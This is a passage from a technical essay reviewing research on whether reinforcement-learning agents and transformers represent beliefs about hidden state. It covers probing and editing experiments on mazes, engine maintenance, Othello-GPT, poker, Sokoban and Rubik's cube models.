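| Maze, length 100 | 5 bits | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, length 50, random moves | 4.5 bits | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | not given | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | not given | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In every environment, networks with more information about the belief earned more reward. But these correlations pool networks from all stages of training, and both quantities rise as a network trains, so some correlation would appear even if neither affected the other. Comparing cell designs at the same stage of training gives better evidence. In the length-50 maze, the designs that earned more reward also had more information about the belief, and the LSTM lagged on both.

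A memory might also work only for the histories its own policy produces. To check this, Lambrechts and colleagues replaced a varying share of the agent's actions, up to all of them, with random ones. They tested only the GRU. Its information about the belief still increased over training in every condition, but it had less when more of the actions were random. This is only mild evidence that the memory meets the reach standard, because the agent had taken random actions 20% of the time during training, so it had already seen histories with some wandering, and the corridor was not made longer.

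### What training throws away

Lambrechts and colleagues also added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its usual observations. As training went on, the memory generally gained information about the original environment and lost information about the added variables. In the GRU, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. The exception was the BRC cell in the maze, which never lost the information about the added variables and, when there were four of them, also failed to learn the task.

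Even an untrained recurrent network retains a lot of information about its past inputs, so the networks have irrelevant information to lose. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, suggest that the dynamics of a large random network map almost every history to a different memory state, which they call a reservoir effect. A sufficiently powerful probe can then recover the belief from a network that has learned nothing. An investigator should therefore run the same probe on the untrained network before attributing a high probe score to training.

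At the end of training in the maze with four added variables, the agent was acting optimally, but the GRU's memory still contained more information about those variables than about the maze. The amount of information a memory contains about something is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent uses it. To measure use, researchers have to change the memory and watch the behaviour, as they have done with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

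The added variables in these experiments were useless by design, but *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) describes a case where reward training discards something an engineer would care about. The agent maintains a simulated turbofan engine that gradually wears out and collects fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear in the sensor readings. The agent's maintenance periodically clears the fouling. The simulator records the true wear and fouling, so the researchers could probe the network for both.

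The researchers compared two ways of training the network's encoder, the part that turns sensor readings into an internal representation. They used PPO, a standard method of training a policy from reward, and JEPA, in which the encoder learns by predicting representations of its input instead of earning reward. The PPO encoder tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, and discarded the wear, while the JEPA encoder recovered the wear better but was insensitive to fouling. The researchers then trained an encoder with JEPA, froze it, and used PPO to train a policy on top. This policy earned as much reward as one trained entirely with PPO, and its representation recovered wear better. Since the policy has to react to fouling, some information about it must still have reached the policy, so the encoder was probably not completely insensitive to it.

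If the probe is right, "keep the engine clean" describes the PPO agent's goal better than "keep the engine in good condition", because the agent can't distinguish a new engine from a badly worn one with the same amount of fouling and will treat them alike. Keeping the engine clean is still a goal about hidden state, since the agent has to infer the fouling from noisy sensors. An agent can track one hidden variable and ignore another, so we may be able to say it has goals about the first but not the second.

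An agent that cared about wear would have no reason to track it if none of its actions affected it, just as Wentworth's agent has no reason to think about things it can't influence, so the missing information doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to wear. But in that case, claiming that it cares about wear wouldn't help us predict its behaviour. Adding an action that repairs wear wouldn't settle the question, because the existing network would have no basis for deciding when to use it, and further training might give the agent a concern for wear that it didn't have before. An investigator who wants to know the agent's current goal can reasonably conclude that wear plays no part in guiding the agent.

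### Equal rewards, different memories

Agents that earn the same reward can have very different memories. Mikulik and colleagues studied networks that face a new task in every episode, such as predicting the flips of a coin with unknown bias or choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. They used 14 such tasks, all simple enough that the researchers could calculate the optimal behaviour, and the trained networks' behaviour was practically indistinguishable from it.

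Mikulik and colleagues then compared each network with an optimal agent that keeps only the necessary statistics, which for the coin are the numbers of heads and tails. They trained one function to translate the network's memory into the optimal agent's statistics and another to translate in the opposite direction, then checked whether each agent could work from the translated version. Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, but the opposite direction often didn't. They think this is because the network's memory holds more than the task requires. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may not be.

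A network that stores the order of the flips can still meet the constancy standard if the value it acts on is the same in both cases. A translation of the whole memory can't show whether that value is the same.

Kuo and colleagues came closer to the value the agent acts on by adding a narrow layer between the recurrent memory and the policy. They trained one version of the agent entirely from reward. In the other, the memory learned by predicting the next observation and reward, and only the policy learned from reward. Earlier work had also trained an agent's memory by prediction, including a 2019 paper in which Gregor and colleagues used generative models of the environment to shape belief states. Kuo and colleagues added a comparison with exact beliefs across a range of tasks.

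In the two-armed bandit, both agents earned close to the optimal reward. But when the researchers mapped the optimal statistics to the contents of the narrow layer, the mean squared error was 0.054 for the reward-trained agent and 0.008 for the predictive agent. Both agents were also close to optimal in the moving-tiger problem with 80% accurate listening, where the errors were 0.063 and 0.018. The reward-trained agent's layer therefore contained more variation that the correct belief couldn't account for. The layer was the same width in both agents, so its narrowness can't explain the difference.

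On harder tasks, the agents' rewards also differed. In the "oracle bandit", one of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the size of its payout reveals which arm pays 5. The best policy is to pull the eleventh arm once and then stay with the arm it indicates. The predictive agent learned this policy, while the reward-trained agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't use the information consistently.

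Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on the moving tiger task with listening that was 70% accurate, then tested them at 80%. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the reward-trained agent −25.6. They take this as evidence that better representations generalise better. The evidence is somewhat weak because the reward-trained agent had already fallen short of the optimum at 70%, so some of the gap may come from having learned the original task less well.

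The JEPA encoder's insensitivity to fouling shows that memory trained by prediction is not always more complete. Kuo and colleagues' tasks have few hidden variables, and nearly all of them affect both the reward and the observations, so an agent that predicts well also tracks what it needs to act well. In the engine, an agent can predict well without tracking everything it needs to act well.

### Walls and flags

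Other studies have probed agents in much richer environments, where nobody could calculate the correct belief. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach given coordinates in simulated houses. The agents could sense their position and heading relative to the start, so the main hidden state was the layout of the walls. The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in, while an agent without memory almost never did.

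The agents tended to follow walls, but this wasn't their whole strategy. A simple wall-following program always reached the goal when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall, but it scored only 46% on a measure of path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the trained agents. Wijmans and colleagues also limited the agent's memory to its most recent observations, and performance improved as they raised the limit to about a thousand steps. Because the agent does worse without its older memories, this experiment tests whether it uses them as well as whether they contain useful information.

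The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when a step forward moved them less than usual. A linear probe of the agents' memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and a probe using just 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The researchers could also decode maps of the free space in a house. In another experiment, they copied an agent's memory at the end of a route into a second agent at the start of the same route. The second agent did much better than it would have without the copied memory and typically skipped the first agent's detours.

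This seems to be because the first agent had forgotten the detours that hadn't helped. Its map kept the features of the house that mattered for reaching the goal, which fits the pattern in the maze and the engine. Such an agent would therefore struggle to pursue a goal about a room it had visited on a detour, even though it once had the relevant information.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, probed agents that played capture the flag in a 3D video game. Two teams try to steal each other's flags, and each player sees only its own first-person view. The researchers trained a linear classifier to read each of 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether a player's teammate was holding the flag, from the agent's internal state. The classifier for whether both flags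 were away from their bases scored 91%, against 70% for a baseline agent trained by playing against itself. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50%. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate had the flag.

Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has knowledge of a fact if the classifier can predict it accurately. This test is too generous by Harding's criteria, because the agent must have the information but need not use it. The test can also be too strict, since a player may be unable to know what is happening at the far end of the map. Grading the memory against the correct belief avoids this problem, but researchers can do that only if they know all the rules of the environment and can calculate with them, so the most precise results come from small tasks like the mazes.

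### Choosing the probe and the variables

The score can also depend heavily on the probe. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, show this with FloWM, a world model trained to predict camera frames rather than to earn reward. FloWM receives 70 steps of frames showing coloured blocks sliding around a room, then predicts the next 70 steps without further frames. Its memory is a grid that represents the floor.

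McMillen and Yilmaz tried to locate the blocks with two probes. The smaller one had 1,282 parameters and examined each grid cell separately. The larger one had about 7 million, more than half as many as FloWM, and could combine information from the whole grid. Both probes were right about 96% of the time for blocks in the camera's view. For blocks outside it, the small probe found 66% and the large one 89%. Both read the same memory, so for some unseen blocks the large probe was working out a position that no single cell stored in a simple form. FloWM may not do the same calculation when it predicts the next frame, and the same doubt applies to any agent whose beliefs only a powerful probe can recover.

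Probing results also depend on which variables researchers choose to look for. Reward training would have seemed to produce a good model of the engine if the engine study had probed only for fouling, and a poor model if it had probed only for wear. Nayebi's memory theorem likewise depends on the investigator's choice of tests. The 200 facts in the capture-the-flag study were ones that people would naturally use to describe the game, so low scores on all 200 probes wouldn't rule out that an agent tracks what it cares about in its own categories.

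## Probing transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back at its whole history at every step, whereas a recurrent network can use only what it has kept in its memory. For each position in its input, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then processes the result.

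A transformer layer can use only what lower layers have already computed. If the last layer produces the finished belief at one position, the lower layers at the next position can't use it. A transformer therefore can't update a belief one observation at a time over a long history. It has to compute the belief again at every position, in no more steps than it has layers.

A failed probe is weaker evidence of forgetting in a transformer than in a recurrent network. A recurrent network that has lost the sign halfway along the corridor will have to guess at the junction. A transformer could attend to the sign only when it has to turn, much as Wentworth's idealised agent computes parts of its model only when it needs them. An investigator who finds nothing in the corridor should therefore probe again at the junction.

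### A fractal of beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions. Their main example, Mess3, moves at random among three hidden states and produces a letter, A, B or C, at each step. Each state produces a different letter most often. The transformer receives only the letters and learns to predict the next one.

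Suppose that before each letter the process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15, and that a state produces its own letter 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. After a single A, an observer who started with no information should assign the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A second A raises the first probability to 0.73. The order of the letters matters, because AB gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17, while BA gives 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17.

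Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new letter squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region. Over many letters, this produces smaller and smaller copies of the same pattern inside itself, so the beliefs the observer can reach form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in the last layer's residual stream, which had 64 numbers at each position. They fitted a linear map from the activations $a$ to the correct beliefs $b$:

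$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. To check that the map hadn't created the pattern, Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief went with which input and refitted the map, which then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal emerged gradually during training.

The Mess3 result has a simpler explanation, however. In Mess3, one can calculate the belief exactly from the correct probabilities for the next letter. A network trained to predict the next letter has to work out those probabilities anyway, so the fractal might reflect only those probabilities.

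Their other process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer needs to remember the first to predict the third. The agent in the corridor has to remember the sign for the same reason. The transformer retained distinctions that would matter only for later predictions. Distances in its representation closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (0.31).

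Shai and colleagues found this representation only when they combined the activations of all the layers, which also gave the linear map more inputs. Somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the task without a linear representation, so trained transformers have one because of their training, not because the task requires it.

It is also unclear what these beliefs are about. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect a network's beliefs to concern the smallest of them. As with the two mazes that no observations could distinguish, learning to predict observations does not favour the actual process over the others.

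### How a transformer calculates a belief

Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network arrives at its beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked this out for Mess3. Just after the attention step, the activations form a fractal that differs from the fractal of beliefs. It matches a formula that starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each observation, as if there had been no others:

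$$\tilde b(s) = P(s) + \sum_i \big[P(s \mid o_i) - P(s)\big]$$

After one "up" reading in the maze, the formula gives $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, which is correct. After two, it gives 1.1, which can't be a probability. The correct belief is 0.94. Three "up" readings and one "down" also give 1.1, and the correct belief is again 0.94, so a later step can convert the formula's output into the correct belief. In Mess3, the feedforward network does the corresponding conversion, from the attention step's fractal to the fractal of beliefs.

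In Mess3 the hidden state keeps changing, so old letters should count for less. The attention weights fall by a constant factor with each step back, largely regardless of what the letters are. With the 0.15 transition probabilities above, the factor is 0.55, so a letter five steps back gets about 5% of the latest letter's weight. This pattern is quite strong evidence that the network approximates Bayesian updating in a form that attention can compute in parallel.

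The same approach works with more than one hidden thing to track. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents, each responding to the other's last action. If each agent has three internal states and one agent has three possible actions, a joint belief about the pair takes 26 numbers to specify, while separate beliefs take only 10. The transformers learned separate beliefs, which linear probes recovered almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992).

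Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way from the original ones to those implied by the new belief. The predictions therefore depend on these beliefs, though the edits didn't work well for every process tested.

### Beliefs in ordinary language models

These networks had trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* whether ordinary language models also track beliefs. They gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Each language model had to work out both how the process behaved and what state it was in. Linear probes fitted to the activations late in the prompt recovered the correct beliefs with peak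 $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99.

Some of that score comes from recent letters alone. Balcells and colleagues also ran the models on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. The probes still scored surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes, but in most cases they scored higher on the real sequences. In two of the families, the activations also contained information about the belief beyond what the next-letter probabilities could account for.

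The models didn't fully use this information in their predictions. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, even though its activations contained enough information to do better. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the prediction shifted towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. They leave open whether later predictions are influenced by the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next letter, which is the part an agent needs in the corridor.

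### A board from a list of moves

The best-known experiments on hidden state in transformers use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must flip at least one line of the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on normal games was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

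Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board rather than reading it from the activations. The higher error rate on the untrained network makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

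Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry by training linear probes to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. These probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the mover, so the network doesn't need to represent colour. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour, while the network represents them by ownership.

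Both teams also edited the board encoded in the network's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream.

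Li and colleagues had to make these edits in several layers because the network could still read the true list of moves. In one of their examples, the layer after the edit restored the original disc. Balcells and colleagues saw a similar repair when they changed beliefs in early layers. So when an edit to a transformer has no lasting effect, the network may simply have recalculated the value from its history.

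When the board state represented in Othello-GPT's activations is edited, the network's predictions follow the edited board, even when that board doesn't match the actual game and couldn't occur in any legal one. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, despite the objection in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) that the causal role of probed board states is not evident.

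### A board or a collection of rules

Later work found that Othello-GPT fills in the board in a much less tidy way than the rules of the game would suggest. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from an earlier study that follows the rule "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule can be wrong, since the move on A4 might have captured discs along a different line. The network apparently combines many such rules, each tied to particular squares.

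Singh and colleagues automated the search for these rules. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board, and the trees accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then disabled the neurons that respond to one of the disc patterns that make a move legal. The probability of the move fell about twice as much when that pattern was on the board as when another pattern made the same move legal. The move usually kept a good part of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

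Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of other mechanisms. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough to find legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in those positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

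Some of this dispute disappears once we separate how the network works out the board from whether it represents one. A network can use a collection of rules to fill in a board and then use the board to choose moves. A transformer also has little alternative to using such rules, because calculating the captures one move at a time would take about 60 layers for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. The rules give us a reason to doubt that the board would stay accurate in unusual games, since a rule that is usually right in random play might fail there. The edits that produced impossible boards don't address this doubt, because they test how the network uses a board and not how it works one out from the moves.

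A different kind of test suggests that the network sorts positions more by which moves are legal next than by the board itself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained sequence models on Othello, then retrained them on small datasets in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. A model that generalises by board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. The models did this only weakly, and tended to generalise by legal next moves instead.

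Two boards can have the same legal moves but very different numbers of discs for each player. An agent that wanted to finish with the most discs would need to distinguish them, while a predictor of legal moves doesn't need to until the difference affects which later moves are legal. The probes show that Othello-GPT has the information to distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues' result suggests that such networks don't readily use this information when they learn something new.

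We also can't use Othello to test whether a network represents uncertainty. The board counts as hidden state because the latest move doesn't reveal it, but the full list of moves determines it, so the correct belief always gives one board a probability of 1. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules, so the same moves can lead to different boards and the network also has to work out which rules apply.

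According to the same paper, a common definition of a "world model" in interpretability research is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. The paper distinguishes this from a model that predicts how the state will change, which is what the term usually means in reinforcement learning. Othello-GPT has something close to a world model in the first sense. An agent with a goal about the board would also need to predict how its own moves would change it.

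### Hidden cards

In poker, some uncertainty remains no matter how closely a player attends to the history. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated six-player hands, then probed it for two properties of a player's hand.

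One probe target was the rank of the player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a nonlinear probe about 98% of the time. But the rank is certain once the player's own cards and the shared cards are in the input, so even these high scores add little to what we know from Othello.

The other property was the player's chance of winning, which depends on cards the player can't see. Kamel and colleagues removed every private card from the input except the first player's. A nonlinear probe's estimates then correlated at 0.59 with winning chances calculated by simulation. The probe did best in the early layers.

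A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to about 35% of the variance. To interpret such a number, one needs the two reference points that Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes. The floor is the score that simple inputs alone would give, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network receives. The fraction of the available range that a probe recovers is then

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

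In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the test data changed. The highest achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the fraction recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The probe's score fell because the data had become less informative, while the network's representation was as good as before.

For poker, a natural floor is how well the player's two private cards alone predict the chance of winning. If the floor were 0.30 and the ceiling 0.90, a score of 0.35 would recover only 8% of the range between them. If the floor were 0.05 and the ceiling 0.40, the same score would recover 86%. Without knowing the actual floor and ceiling, we can't tell whether 0.59 is impressive.

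A better test of whether the network has beliefs about the other players' cards would use their bets. Suppose the first player holds two kings in two games with the same visible cards. In one game everyone else bets cautiously, and in the other an opponent raises heavily. The heavy raise suggests strong cards, so the player's estimated chance of winning should usually be lower in that game. A network that only scores the visible cards would give the same estimate in both. Kamel and colleagues didn't probe for the opponents' cards or report any edits to the network's estimates.

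The study's theory also predicts a simpler representation than the one tested, because the probability of any future event is a linear function of the belief state. If the network stored its belief in a linear form, as the Mess3 transformers did, a linear probe should recover the chance of winning. For now, the study is good evidence that the network evaluates the cards it is shown, but weak evidence that it has beliefs about the hidden cards.

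### Transformers that act

Othello-GPT predicts moves without trying to win, and the Mess3 transformers predict sequences that don't come from a game. So a network can learn to track hidden state just by learning to predict, without anything that looks like a goal. Finding a belief state in a predictor is therefore weak evidence about whether it has goals or what they are.

But a model trained to predict an agent's actions becomes an agent itself if someone carries out the actions it predicts. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the actions of expert agents in a grid, where each expert had to visit coloured squares in a certain order. The transformer never received the experts' goals, but linear probes could read an expert's current subgoal from the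 transformer's activations, and their predictions became more confident as the expert's movements gave more evidence.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a small "controller" for each subgoal, which changes the activations in one layer so that the transformer heads for that subgoal. When they switched controllers on in the right order, the transformer completed longer tasks than any in its training, with the subgoals in new orders. The controllers worked best in the middle layers, although probes could still read the subgoal well in the last layer. The layer where a probe reads a variable best may therefore be a poor place to change it.

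The hidden variable in this experiment is an expert's goal, so the result provides little evidence about whether the transformer tracks hidden parts of the grid. The experiment also shows why a goal that a probe finds inside a network may not be the network's own. When the transformer predicts an expert, the subgoal it represents is the expert's. We would have reason to attribute that subgoal to the transformer only if it also guided the transformer's own actions.

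In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's actions follow from the beliefs read from its activations. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid. It received the full grid as text at every step, so nothing was hidden. They used probes to estimate the agent's belief about the current state and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. They measured how much expected value the agent lost by not choosing the best action under that belief.

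In the maze, an agent that gives the upper arm a probability of 0.8 but takes the lower arm loses $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. An agent that takes the upper arm loses nothing by this measure, even if the sign was misleading. Okcu and colleagues found that the average loss was 0.47 when they made the model act immediately and 0.27 when they let it reason in writing first. Its actions were more consistent with the beliefs in its activations when it reasoned first.

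But those beliefs had also become harder to decode. A probe placed the agent within one square of its true location 95.5% of the time before the reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The location was in the prompt throughout, so the agent could still look it up. The estimates of what the agent valued were also poor. They predicted 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, when guessing among the four possible actions would give 25%. The exact size of the gap therefore deserves little weight.

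The interventions are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model a piece of reasoning from a different decision, its action followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the activations had much less effect, even where the probes worked well. Written reasoning lets a transformer get around its main limitation, because a finished conclusion is available to later positions from the first layer. It works like a recurrent network's memory, but in words. Probing only the activations at the moment of action could miss a belief the agent has written down.

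Language-model agents don't always keep such a record well. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that when part of the environment is hidden, these agents' policies drift as the history grows. They added a separate program that calculates the correct belief state from a given model of the environment, and showed the language model only that belief state. In the tiger problem and a simulated network attack, the resulting agent earned more reward and had better-calibrated beliefs than the language-model agents used for comparison, including one that tracked its beliefs in ordinary language.

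This suggests that the language models weren't tracking hidden state well enough on their own, though they may have had the information and failed to use it. With the program attached, the system as a whole tracks hidden state, but the program does the tracking rather than the trained network. Because the belief is explicit, an investigator can read it, or change it to see how the agent responds, without a probe.

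## Editing the representation to see whether the agent uses it

When a separate program calculates an agent's belief, as in Chattopadhayay and Halder's system, an investigator can change the belief directly. In a trained network, the investigator first has to find it. A probe can suggest where it is, but a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. A powerful probe may have computed the answer itself, as the larger FloWM probe seems to have done for some unseen blocks. Or the network may store information it doesn't use, like the irrelevant variables that stayed in the GRU's memory long after the agent had found the best policy. To test whether an agent's choices depend on a value, researchers change the value and watch what the agent does.

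### What a convincing edit needs

Suppose the maze-runner has read one "up" sign and stores the log-odds, 1.39, in a single memory cell. Halfway along the corridor, we overwrite the cell with −1.39, the value it would hold after a "down" sign. If the agent uses the cell as its belief about the treasure's side, it should walk to the junction as before and then turn down. The treasure is still in the upper arm in 80% of these episodes, so the agent's expected reward should fall from 3.18 to 0.72.

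Overwriting a belief is a stronger test than erasing it. Many kinds of damage could make an agent guess, but damage is much less likely to make it turn consistently towards the wrong arm. For that to happen, the rest of the network has to use the cell's value the way our interpretation predicts.

A smaller edit can test whether the cell represents a probability or only a direction. For this test, the junction also offers a guaranteed prize worth 0.9 times as much as the treasure. If the cell represents a probability, raising its value from 1.39 to 2.77 raises that probability from 0.8 to 0.94, so the agent should give up the prize and enter the upper arm.

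We also need to test edits that shouldn't make the agent turn down. If a random change of the same size makes it turn down, the network may be fragile. If changing the represented distance to the junction makes it turn down, the turn doesn't depend specifically on the treasure's side. We also need to know how often the agent turns down without any edit.

The prediction has to be specific because agents can depend on memories that shouldn't matter. Wang, He and colleagues find in *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* that agents' value estimates can spread credit over irrelevant parts of the history. Editing such an agent's memory of an irrelevant event might well change its behaviour without showing that it tracks hidden state.

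In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) show how much the comparisons matter. They trained a recurrent network with a memory of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They then edited the memory once, aiming to change one disc's velocity, and let the network predict the next 12 steps without observations. The edits, which used only four directions in the memory, passed every test in two of three newly trained networks and all but one in the third. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong time didn't reproduce the effect.

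Edits to a disc's position also seemed to work at first, but the shifts were evidently too small for the test to detect whether an edit had any effect. The predicted path was close enough to the correct one to pass in all three networks, for each of three sizes of shift. Random edits passed just as often, and so did leaving the memory alone.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

The best-known edits to an agent trained by reinforcement learning were made to one that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent trained for 250 million steps. It was "model-free", meaning that its designers hadn't built in a model of how moves change the board.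 Each of its three recurrent layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid and updates them three times before each move.

The researchers first looked for a plan. One linear probe took the 32 numbers at a square and predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from, if it ever did. Another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the agent's activations contained information about its future moves that a linear probe couldn't extract from the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, which suggests that the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

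They then examined how the plan develops. In their examples, the decoded moves form paths that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the agent starts with a direct route and replaces it with a longer one when the direct route turns out to be blocked. The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, as expected if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

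In the last step, Bush and colleagues rewrote the plan. They designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Without an edit, it took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried to change the agent's path in 200 levels and a box's path in another 200. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

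| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe's vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often succeeded about 30% of the time, though the rate varied widely between sets of vectors. This is probably because there are only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one may send it along the long one. The 56.2% success rate in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The strongest result is for box paths in the third layer, where the probe's vectors worked 80.6% of the time and random vectors almost never did.

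*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network makes its plans. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a path square by square. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and cancel its last few steps, so that another path can replace them. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

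But a Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so the game has no hidden state. The edits changed what the agent was going to do, not how it represented the current board. Researchers could test for hidden state in the same way by covering part of the board, editing the agent's memory of where a covered box is, and checking whether the agent goes to the edited position to push the box.

### A cube and two simulators

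In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) edited transformers' representations of the state of a Rubik's cube. They trained the transformers to take a scrambled cube and predict a shortest sequence of moves that solves it. The input never includes the cube's later states, so the transformers have to work them out from the starting position and the moves so far, much as Othello-GPT works out its board. Some of the transformers learned only to predict the moves. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either in an earlier stage of training with random moves or at the same time as the solutions.

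Gupta and colleagues then used linear probes to replace the current cube in the activations with another. The new cube was equally far from being solved but shared no good moves with the original, so the network's next move would show which cube it was using. Transformers that had learned to predict the cube's colours made good moves for the new cube more often than the others did, for both 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 cubes. The researchers conclude that these transformers rely more on their representation of the cube.

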